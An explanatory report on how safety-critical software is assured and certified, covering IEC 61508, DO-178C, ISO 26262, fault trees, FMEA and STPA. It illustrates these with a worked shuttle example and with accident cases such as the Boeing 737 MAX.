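# The limits of current safety assurance for complex computer-controlled systems

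## How computer-controlled systems are approved today

Computers now fly airliners, brake cars, deliver drugs to patients and shut down chemical plants when pressure gets too high. Before such a system enters service, someone has to decide that it is safe enough, and several industries support that decision in much the same way. Engineers work out what could go wrong, grade how bad it would be, use stricter development methods where failure would be worse, and give the evidence to reviewers who did not do the work.

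The core of this method predates software. It was developed for relays, valves and hydraulic lines, which wear out or break in ways engineers can list. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls that safety logic in industrial plant ran on electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted whether anyone should use them for safety at all. A relay circuit was easy to follow, whereas a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it.

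### The basic terms

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, here safety, and the work that produces that confidence. Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or a body acting for it, that a system meets the applicable requirements. A maker may have good grounds for confidence without a certificate, or hold a certificate based on weak evidence.

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are right for its use. An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. If it delivers exactly the rate on its display, it passes verification on that point. But a worn key can register twice, so that a nurse who types 10 gets 100. If the requirements don't cover this fault, validation is meant to find the gap.

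A hazard is a system state that, together with certain conditions in the environment, leads to harm. For example, brakes that release by themselves are a hazard, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on what is in front of the car. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Engineers usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, a definition Lundteigen takes from the international electrotechnical vocabulary. This definition requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. An integrity level is a grade that sets how strictly a function must be developed and checked, based on the harm its failure could cause. Depending on the standard, it is called a SIL, ASIL or DAL.

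*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, while an error is a mistake, for instance in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. The distinction matters for software because software does not wear out as a pump seal does, and any defect in a program was already there when its maker delivered it.

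### Three standards and their numbers

IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Manufacturers apply it directly to products they sell in several sectors, and committees have derived sector standards from it for process plant, railways, nuclear power and cars. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical target. For a function that has to act less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the target is a probability of failing when called on. For a function that acts more often or all the time, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

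| Level | Probability of failure per demand (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

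A very low failure rate means a required rate below about one dangerous failure in ten million hours, as in the bottom two rows of the table. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, though railway signalling depends on it. She also explains that the standard uses levels as well as failure rates because the rates, which are used in reliability calculations, leave out some kinds of failure and give engineers no guidance on how to write or review software. The levels provide that guidance through requirements on design, tools and procedures, which become more numerous and stricter as the level rises.

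DO-178C governs the software in aircraft. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish it jointly, and the FAA accepts it as one means of showing compliance. It sorts software into Levels A to E by the worst effect a failure could have, and sets 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D. It sets no target failure rate for software. The rules for aircraft systems as a whole set those rates. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA final rule, standardised the criteria in those rules for large aircraft, including their flight controls and engines. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, for a catastrophic one, which involves multiple deaths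 and usually the loss of the aircraft. Generally, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure from an objective of less than one accident caused by systems in ten million flight hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allows each a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours.

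Nobody waits that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can go unnoticed. If the hidden failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of already being present, and the second failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the design meets the target. The FAA works through this case, but warns that such arithmetic is generally insufficient by itself and should supplement engineering judgement.

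There is no comparable multiplication for errors. According to the FAA's guidance, exhaustive testing and direct inspection can completely characterise a simple system. With complex or highly integrated systems, engineers either cannot determine all the states or cannot run all the tests needed, so applicants may use "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigour of this work depends on how bad a malfunction would be. Level A therefore means that a team developed the software in the way regulators expect when failure would be catastrophic, not that anyone has shown it to fail less than once in a billion hours.

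ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of production road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the driver or others could avert the harm. Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) gives brake light control as an example of ASIL B.

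### One function from start to finish

Imagine an electric shuttle that carries a dozen passengers between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 25 km/h, with no driver or attendant aboard. It shares the street with people on foot. Cameras and a laser scanner watch the road, a neural network picks out pedestrians, conventional software decides whether to brake, and a controller applies the brakes. (The shuttle and its figures are invented.)

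The team begins with hazard identification. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff consider what would happen if each function were missing, late, too weak or activated when not needed. They identify two hazards for braking. The shuttle might not brake for a pedestrian in its path, or it might brake hard when no one is there and throw standing passengers to the floor. The team then traces possible causes, perhaps with a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures combine.

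The team next rates the risk. A failure to brake could kill someone, the shuttle meets pedestrians on every trip, and there is no driver to brake instead. Under ISO 26262, that combination leads to ASIL D. If the team used IEC 61508 and settled on SIL 3, the braking function could have at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Fifty shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would then have at most one such failure every fifty years on average. At the weak end of SIL 2, they would have one every five years.

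The requirements start with a general one, that the shuttle shall stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path. Engineers break this into requirements specific enough to build to. At 25 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the shuttle needs about 9.5 metres to stop. The team therefore requires the detection software to report any pedestrian within 15 metres in at most 0.3 seconds, and allows the brake controller the remaining 0.2 seconds.

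During design, the team adds a second brake circuit with its own power supply, so that one broken part cannot disable both circuits. Programmers write the conventional software under strict coding rules, colleagues review it, and everyone keeps records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This is the first stage at which the neural network is hard to fit into the process. It is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, so reviewers cannot point to the lines of code that recognise a pedestrian.

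The next step is testing, first of single modules and then of the assembled vehicle, with dummies on a test track. Among other things, the integrity level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. An assessor independent of the project then examines the results. In many industries the developer presents them as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Approval is the last step before the vehicle carries passengers, but the sixteen-phase life cycle in IEC 61508 continues through operation, maintenance and modification to decommissioning.

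### What the standards have in common

The three standards use different vocabularies and grade things differently. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, nevertheless found the same few ideas beneath them, and called these the "4+1" principles, because the last one cuts across the other four. In paraphrase:

1. Developers define software safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to each system hazard.
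2. They preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail.
3. They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
4. They identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that the design itself introduced.
5. (The "+1".) They establish confidence in all of this in proportion to the software's contribution to system risk.

Past failures illustrate each principle. The infusion pump that reads one keystroke as several is an example of the first, and software problems of this kind contributed to a recall in 2010. For the second, Hawkins and colleagues use the Airbus A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. Its spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy in the air, which is a sound requirement. The detailed design defined "on the ground" as having enough weight on both main landing gear or, for the spoilers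 only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, with its weight on one side, and the wheel on the ground skidded over standing water without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the software blocked the spoilers and thrust reversers, as its requirements specified. The pilots could not override it, and two people died.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the third principle. The probable cause was a software error that shut the descent engines down too early, and the software had not been tested enough with false touchdown signals. A Boeing 777 flight from Perth in 2005 illustrates the fourth. One accelerometer had failed four years earlier, and the software correctly ignored it. But the design let a restart erase the record of the fault, and when the backup accelerometer also failed, the software went back to using the broken one. The crew landed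 the aircraft by disconnecting the autopilot and overriding its commands.

The fifth is about where to focus effort. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 has no backup, so it needed the highest level of assurance. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the engineers judged the two systems independent, they could accept a lower level of assurance for the software.

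Hawkins and colleagues also compared the principles with the text of the standards and found that some are covered better than others. Demonstrating that software meets its requirements is the core of all three documents. For the second principle, the standards require traceable links between requirements but give less guidance on preserving their meaning from one level to the next, the step that failed at Warsaw. The fourth principle gets the least attention. The standards assign hazard analysis to the system level and leave software developers to show that the software meets the requirements they are given.

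### Who gives permission

An authority must approve airliners, nuclear power stations and some medical devices before they go into use. For other products, the maker declares that the product complies and is held accountable afterwards through recalls and lawsuits. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, whereas in Europe a government authority approves each vehicle type before sale. So the permission our shuttle needs depends on where it runs, even if the engineering is identical.

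Private certificates fill part of the gap between the two. For IEC 61508, Lundteigen names the German TÜV companies and Exida as recognised certifiers of products. Such certificates usually cover a component. Red Hat's in-vehicle version of Linux, for example, received one in 2025 as "capable for use in ASIL B applications", but a carmaker that uses it still has to show that the car is safe.

Review before a product is sold is often combined with correction afterwards. Makers of infusion pumps notify the US Food and Drug Administration before they market a device. The agency still recorded 87 pump recalls and more than 56,000 problem reports between 2005 and 2009, and about one per cent of the reports involved deaths. Software caused only some of these recalls and problems, and Hawkins and colleagues give no breakdown.

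### Five assumptions

The procedures rest on five assumptions. These made good sense for the hardware the process came from, and the guidance for airliners illustrates each one.

1. Accidents come from component failure. The FAA allows that errors can contribute to a dangerous condition, but the calculation that leads to 10⁻⁹ counts failing parts. Errors get rigour and no number.
2. Failures are independent. The multiplication of a thousandth by a millionth is legitimate only if the two failures have nothing to do with each other. The FAA guards this point carefully: it treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.
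3. Requirements can be written completely. Developers have to validate that their requirements are "complete and correct" before verification against them means very much.
4. Tests represent use. Equipment should operate in conditions no more severe than those for which its maker qualified it, which supposes that somebody knew the conditions in advance.
5. The approved product stays as it was. A finding that a catastrophe is "extremely improbable" holds for aircraft that people build to the approved design, and operate and maintain by approved procedures. Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, lists the assumption that systems remain static through their lifetime among the reasons why safety work is often not cost-effective.

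Critics argue that complex software breaks all five. A program can meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident without any part breaking. Software also connects components that the calculation treats as separate. Nobody can list in advance everything a vehicle among pedestrians will have to deal with, and tests cover only a small fraction of the situations that matter. Makers also keep changing software after approval, sometimes every few weeks. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

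Specialists also disagree about the remedy. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers need to supplement existing methods, especially where machine learning does the perceiving and deciding. Morris and Brat (2025) of NASA, in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, find it unclear whether any path to certification exists for such systems, though their own programme works by carefully modifying current industry standards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute the difficulty to the requirement that engineers understand critical components almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned parts as little as possible and guard them with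 simpler systems.

The present approval process seems to work in aviation. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) looked for explanations of why aircraft software certification has been effective. He expected new problems to come mainly from the growing interaction and integration of systems, both in the aircraft and in the air traffic system around it.

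## Hazard analysis and accidents in which nothing breaks

Every later step of the approval process depends on the hazard analysis. If the shuttle team misses a hazard, nobody writes a requirement against it or tests for it. If the team underrates a hazard, the integrity level comes out too low and the developers do too little checking. In *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, Ladkin and Sieker (2014) point out that IEC 61508 requires engineers to derive software safety requirements from a hazard analysis done before they develop the software. They think this order is right, and they repeat, with reservations, a rule of thumb that an error costs five to ten times as much to correct for each stage of development that passes before someone finds it.

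Hazard analysis relies mostly on two methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up, and fault tree analysis works from the top down (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, 2019).

### From the part to the accident, and back

In an FMEA, the analyst takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. A few rows for the shuttle might look like this:

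| Part | How it fails | Effect on the brakes | Effect on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal in circuit A | Leaks | Circuit A loses pressure | Circuit B stops the shuttle alone |
| Valve in circuit A | Sticks shut | Circuit A does not respond | Circuit B stops the shuttle alone |
| Valve in circuit A | Sticks open | Circuit A brakes without a command | Standing passengers may fall |
| Wheel-speed sensor | Reads zero while the wheel turns | Software registers a standstill | Shuttle switches to a weaker holding brake while still moving |

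The table grows long, but an analyst who works from the parts list will find it hard to overlook a part. The weakness is that each row normally covers only one failure.

A fault tree begins with the event nobody wants and works down through its possible causes. Where any one of several causes would be enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate. Where all of them have to occur together, the analyst uses an AND gate. Here is a small tree for the shuttle's brakes, with invented failure rates:

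- Neither brake circuit works (AND)
  - Circuit A has failed (OR)
    - power supply: 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour
    - valve: 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour
    - seal: 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour
  - Circuit B has failed (OR)
    - the same three causes at the same rates

For rare events, the rates below an OR gate add up, so each circuit fails at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the shuttle checks both circuits every morning and then runs for ten hours, and a failure during the day stays hidden until the next check, the chance that a particular circuit fails on a particular day is 10 × 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in two thousand. The chance that both fail is the square of that, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per day, or an average of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The SIL 3 limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design passes by a factor of four.

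The squaring assumes that the two circuits fail independently. Suppose that 2 per cent of circuit failures have a cause that disables both circuits at once, such as a bad batch of seals or road salt in both connectors. These shared failures alone occur at 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is forty times the figure from the multiplication and ten times the limit. To stay under the limit, the team would have to keep the shared portion below about 0.15 per cent and would need evidence that it was that low.

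The tree also leaves out the program that commands both circuits. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study by Prokop, describes how one error can affect all redundant computers in the same way at the same moment if they run identical software. (The section on testing discusses whether separately written programs would help.) An analyst can add the program to the tree with an OR gate just below the top, but nobody has a failure rate to assign to it.

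### When the requirement is the mistake

An industrial plant had a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and someone made another supply available. One day somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe kept its pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter on failures of this kind in process plants, points out that the instrument could detect low pressure, as its designers had specified, but not the loss of water they wanted it to detect.

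An FMEA of that alarm would have covered a blocked sensor and a broken bell, but probably not an alarm that was working perfectly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that this gap makes the usual methods fail once software takes control, an argument she has developed with colleagues.

Reliable parts, spares and trained operators aren't enough to make a system safe, because accidents can happen without any part or person failing. A program can satisfy its requirements every time and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Making the program more reliable doesn't help, since it would only follow those requirements more consistently. Redundancy doesn't help either if every copy follows the same requirement.

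The usual calculation of risk fails at the same point, because engineers estimate the likelihood of an accident from the failure rates of components, and a wrong requirement has no failure rate. In Leveson's view, the same is true of modern operators. It may once have been possible to measure how often people misread a gauge or pressed the wrong button, but operators now supervise computers, which is a much more complicated job, and the design of the software can itself lead them into error.

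Her conclusion that nobody can put a meaningful probability on any of this is stronger than necessary for the argument. There is in principle a rate at which the shuttle will meet situations that its requirements mishandle, and it depends on the street and the weather. Engineers can't compute that rate from the parts, the way they use the brake tree to compute the failure probability of two circuits. The sections on testing and operating experience discuss whether they can estimate it by watching the whole system run. For a hazard analysis done before the system exists, her conclusion largely holds in practice, because the analysts still have no probability to enter.

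Leveson and her colleagues want changes well beyond hazard analysis. They would put much more of the effort into the early stages, before anyone writes code, and would stop treating assurance as something to do after the design is finished. They want:

- new ways to find safety requirements for the whole system and pass them down to its components, including any that use AI
- specification languages that are rigorous but that experts from other fields can read and review
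- simpler software designs, and methods suited to very large programs
- human factors specialists, software engineers and other engineers working on one design together
- hazard analysis that covers more than failures
- certification that doesn't depend on probabilities nobody can obtain
- better control of changes after approval, with a record of the assumptions behind the design

Much of this is a research programme, and they present it as one. They offer a worked-out method only for the hazard analysis.

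### How often are requirements to blame?

The case for all this depends on the empirical claim that flawed requirements are the largest single contributor to accidents involving software. Some figures are available to check that claim.

The most familiar figures on the causes of control system incidents come from "Out of Control", a booklet by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the HSE analysed 34 incidents and attributed 44 per cent of them mainly to inadequate specification. It attributed 20 per cent to changes after commissioning, 15 per cent to design and implementation, 15 per cent to operation and maintenance, and 6 per cent to installation and commissioning.

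The 44 per cent figure represents fifteen of 34 incidents. Even if those 34 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. The sample was probably not random, since the page for the second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) describes a booklet meant to raise awareness, with case studies of obvious, preventable defects. The analysis of incidents dates from the first edition in 1995 and covers control systems in general, many of which must have contained little or no software.

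The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. She examined safety-related software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that had made the mistake more likely. Safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, whereas other errors had more to do with design. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements.

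This supports Leveson's argument, but not completely. In about half of the safety-related faults on each spacecraft (52 per cent on Voyager, 47 per cent on Galileo), the software did not meet its functional requirements because somebody had misunderstood them. These faults differ from those in which a program correctly implements a bad requirement, and checking the program against its requirements has at least some chance of catching them. The testers did catch these errors before launch.

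Prokop's collection covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which automation behaved unexpectedly, most of which did real damage. Her team reviewed each incident and judged that additional code could have averted 40 per cent of them. These include cases of missing requirements, unexpected inputs and models that misdescribed the physical world. Only about 18 per cent of the incidents were traditional programming errors, and none of the 55 came from a compiler or an operating system.

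Prokop calls these judgements subjective, and they were made with hindsight. She also doubts that missing code always means a missing requirement in any useful sense. In 2007 the navigation and communication systems of F-22 fighters failed as the aircraft crossed the international date line. She suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem than a requirement that the software cope with the date line. Only eight of the 55 incidents involved aircraft, and the study does not try to establish root causes.

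Root causes often can't be determined from accident reports. When Leveson compared spacecraft accidents, she found several official reports in which investigators implicated the software without examining how it was developed. Investigators can't report that a requirement was wrong if they don't ask where it came from.

Requirements problems are the largest category in the HSE's figures and a leading source of dangerous errors in Lutz's, and Prokop's figures point the same way. This is decent support for the claim that requirements are the biggest single problem, but it is not enough to support the stronger claim, which Leveson also makes, that many or even most software-related accidents involve software that did exactly what its specification required.

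In practice, engineers also keep discovering requirements after the requirements phase ends. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found that this continues during and after the deployment of complicated systems such as spacecraft. Lutz's 1993 recommendations resemble much of Leveson's list: examining interfaces closely, identifying hazards early, and keeping teams talking to each other. But Lutz recommended formal, mathematical specification as a supplement to ordinary language, while Leveson worries that it makes requirements harder to review for the experts who might notice what is wrong with them.

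### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model. Boeing found that in certain conditions the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reported angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

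On 29 October 2018 the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered every push until the final few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

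Boeing's functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list and rate dangerous conditions, included the possibility that MCAS would, without cause, move the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing rated this "major". On the FAA's present scale, a major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. According to AirInsight, the Indonesian investigators noted that this rating did not require Boeing to examine the condition with an FMEA and a fault tree, which were mandatory only for "hazardous" and "catastrophic" conditions.

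The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed, among other things, that:

- pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure
- countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength
- they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column
- they would follow the procedures they had learned by heart

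Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. It also expected pilots to respond correctly within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Indonesia's investigators gave assumed response times, control forces and crew workload separate treatment in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

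Boeing tested this hazard with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to the movement whatever its cause. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Because the engineers did not simulate the sensor fault, the pilots in the simulator received none of these warnings. The stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include them either.

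During development, Boeing also raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, more than the original safety assessment specified, according to the Indonesian report quoted in the Anchorage Daily News (2019). Accounts differ on how far Boeing tested the change. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had evaluated movement up to the maximum and that a second evaluation, after a March 2016 revision, had not changed the rating. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations.

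If MCAS misfired at the highest rate allowed for a major condition, and every incorrect response caused a crash, crews would have to respond correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 to limit crashes to one per billion flight hours. The NTSB examined three flights with the fault, one of which landed safely. That was the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the accident, when a different crew switched off the electric trim after several activations.

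The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One asked for better tools to validate assumptions about pilots. Another, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), asked for similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft. The problem lay as much in the FAA's guidance as at Boeing. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the FAA had let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots without clear direction on what happens when several alerts go off together.

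Critics of failure-based analysis often use this case, but it only partly fits their argument, because a sensor broke or at least gave badly wrong readings. An FMEA row for "angle-of-attack sensor reads high" could have listed the effects on MCAS, the stick shaker and the alerts together. Boeing did not have to write that row for the MCAS hazard because of the hazard's rating, which rested on an untested belief about people. Prokop's team nevertheless classed the 737 MAX among its "unknown-unknowns", problems that a project could not have discovered with reasonable effort. This classification is hard to accept, because feeding the simulator a false sensor reading would have produced the missing alerts.

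Makers of automated vehicles rely on people in much the same way when they expect someone to take over. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reports the view of some thirty specialists that there is often too little time to do so. Its example is the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not slow down, and the person who was supposed to intervene was looking at a phone.

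### STPA on the shuttle

Leveson and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in response. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone or something gave an unsafe command or a necessary command never came. A broken part is one of several possible causes. The method has four steps. For the shuttle, suppose that a supervisor in a control room can also set it moving again after a stop.

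**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** The losses are death or injury to pedestrians and passengers. The team lists the hazards that could cause them, including the two it already has, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking hard for no reason. It might add a third, because the shuttle serves a hospital and could block an ambulance if it stops in the wrong place. Thieme and colleagues describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in the street in 2022 and held up traffic for a couple of hours, so stopping is not always the safe choice.

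The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. The supervisor commands the driving software, which commands the brake controller, which operates the brakes. The wheel-speed sensors, cameras and laser scanner send information back, and the supervisor receives video.

**Step 3: find the unsafe commands.** The team goes through each command and asks how it could be dangerous in four ways:

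| Problem with the command | Example: "brake" |
|---|---|
| It does not come | A pedestrian is in the path and the software sends no command |
| It comes when it should not | The software orders full braking on an empty street |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The command comes a second late, and the shuttle needs 16.4 metres to stop instead of 9.5 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software ends the braking while the shuttle is still moving |

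Step 4 is to work out how each case in the table could happen. The one in the last row could happen if the shuttle brakes on wet leaves and its wheels lock. The wheel-speed sensors correctly read zero, since the wheels are not turning. The requirements define zero wheel speed as a standstill, so the software switches to the weaker holding brake, and the shuttle slides on towards the pedestrian. Every part has worked, but the definition of a standstill is wrong, much as the definition of "on the ground" was wrong at Warsaw.

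Analysts also consider why the supervisor might release the shuttle with a child in front of it. The child may be below the camera's view, and the thirty previous stops that morning may all have been false alarms. These scenarios lead to new requirements. The software must use something other than the wheels to confirm that the shuttle has stopped, and it must refuse a release while the laser scanner detects anything close to the bumper.

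The older method, FMEA, came close to identifying the problem because its table included the wheel-speed sensor. But the failure it recorded was a broken sensor, for which the natural remedy is a second sensor, and both would read zero on wet leaves. STPA would record a leaking seal only as one reason why the brakes did not respond, and would not help calculate the figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

An example written to explain a method can't show how much more a real team would find by using it. Comparing the number of hazards each method lists is also a poor test, because an FMEA has an entry for each way a part can fail and an STPA has one for each unsafe command in each situation. A fair trial would give the same design to separate teams of similar experience, merge the duplicates, record the hours and compare the results with what later went wrong in service. Leveson and her colleagues point to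 STPA's rapid adoption by industry and to the standards now emerging for it. That is good evidence that engineers feel the need for something new, but it is little help in estimating how many hazards they would have missed without STPA.

### What STPA cannot supply

The most common complaint about STPA is that it produces no probabilities. Airliner rules require them, and a team with two hundred scenarios and a limited budget has to decide which to deal with first. Supporters reply that no one can honestly put a number on a wrong requirement or a confused supervisor, and that an invented number does harm because people mistake it for knowledge. That is fair for software and people, but it is no reason to give up probabilities for valves and seals, where fault trees work well. Thieme and colleagues summarise earlier workshops in which specialists found that many existing methods fail to model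 hardware, software and people together. The specialists wanted a framework with both qualitative and quantitative methods. STPA models all three together, but another method has to supply the quantitative analysis.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. One team may leave out of the control structure a supervisor whom another team would include, and so never consider what she might do. Fault trees also depend on the analyst's judgement, as did Boeing's rating of MCAS. STPA at least documents the control structure, so a reviewer can check whether anyone is missing.

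Completeness is the hardest problem. The four questions in step 3 cover the ways a given command can go wrong fairly thoroughly, but only for commands in the diagram and in situations that someone has thought of. Ladkin and Sieker observe that proving a negative means showing that one has considered every possible case, and that this difficulty arises in hazard analysis as well as in writing requirements. If nobody on the shuttle team thinks of ambulances, both the STPA and the fault tree will omit the blocked hospital entrance.

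## What strict development and code verification can show

DO-178C sets objectives for each integrity level, for example that the code complies with its requirements, and lets developers choose how to meet them. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks a requirement or a piece of code can't be the person who wrote it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the aircraft system, per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
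|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 2 |

The number of objectives increases most between Levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independent checks for twelve more objectives than Level B does.

The links between requirements, code and tests have to run in both directions. Tracing requirements to code reveals any that nobody implemented, and tracing code back to requirements reveals any code that nobody asked for. Some requirements, called "derived" requirements, arise only during design and don't come from a higher-level requirement. For example, the shuttle's programmers might decide that the brake controller restarts if it receives no data for a tenth of a second. That could briefly leave the shuttle without brakes, so someone has to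 consider how derived requirements affect the safety of the whole system.

The FAA leaves much of the oversight to representatives whom it approves but the manufacturers employ. Rushby concedes that this may look like a fox guarding a henhouse. The argument for it is that insiders know their system better than a visiting reviewer could, and that the FAA could not supply enough reviewers itself. Even so, certification takes more time and money than any other part of developing safety-critical software, according to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022).

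### Full coverage of an incomplete decision

Level A adds two objectives, one of which is a stricter rule for tests. At Level B, the tests must make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), so the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the shuttle's software orders the brakes on if (A and B) or C, where:

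- A: the nearest pedestrian whom the neural network has detected is within 15 metres
- B: that pedestrian is in the shuttle's path
- C: the laser scanner detects an object just in front of the bumper

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
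| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, which shows that A affects it. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. For Level B, tests 1 and 2 would have been enough, but C is false in both, so they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the laser scanner.

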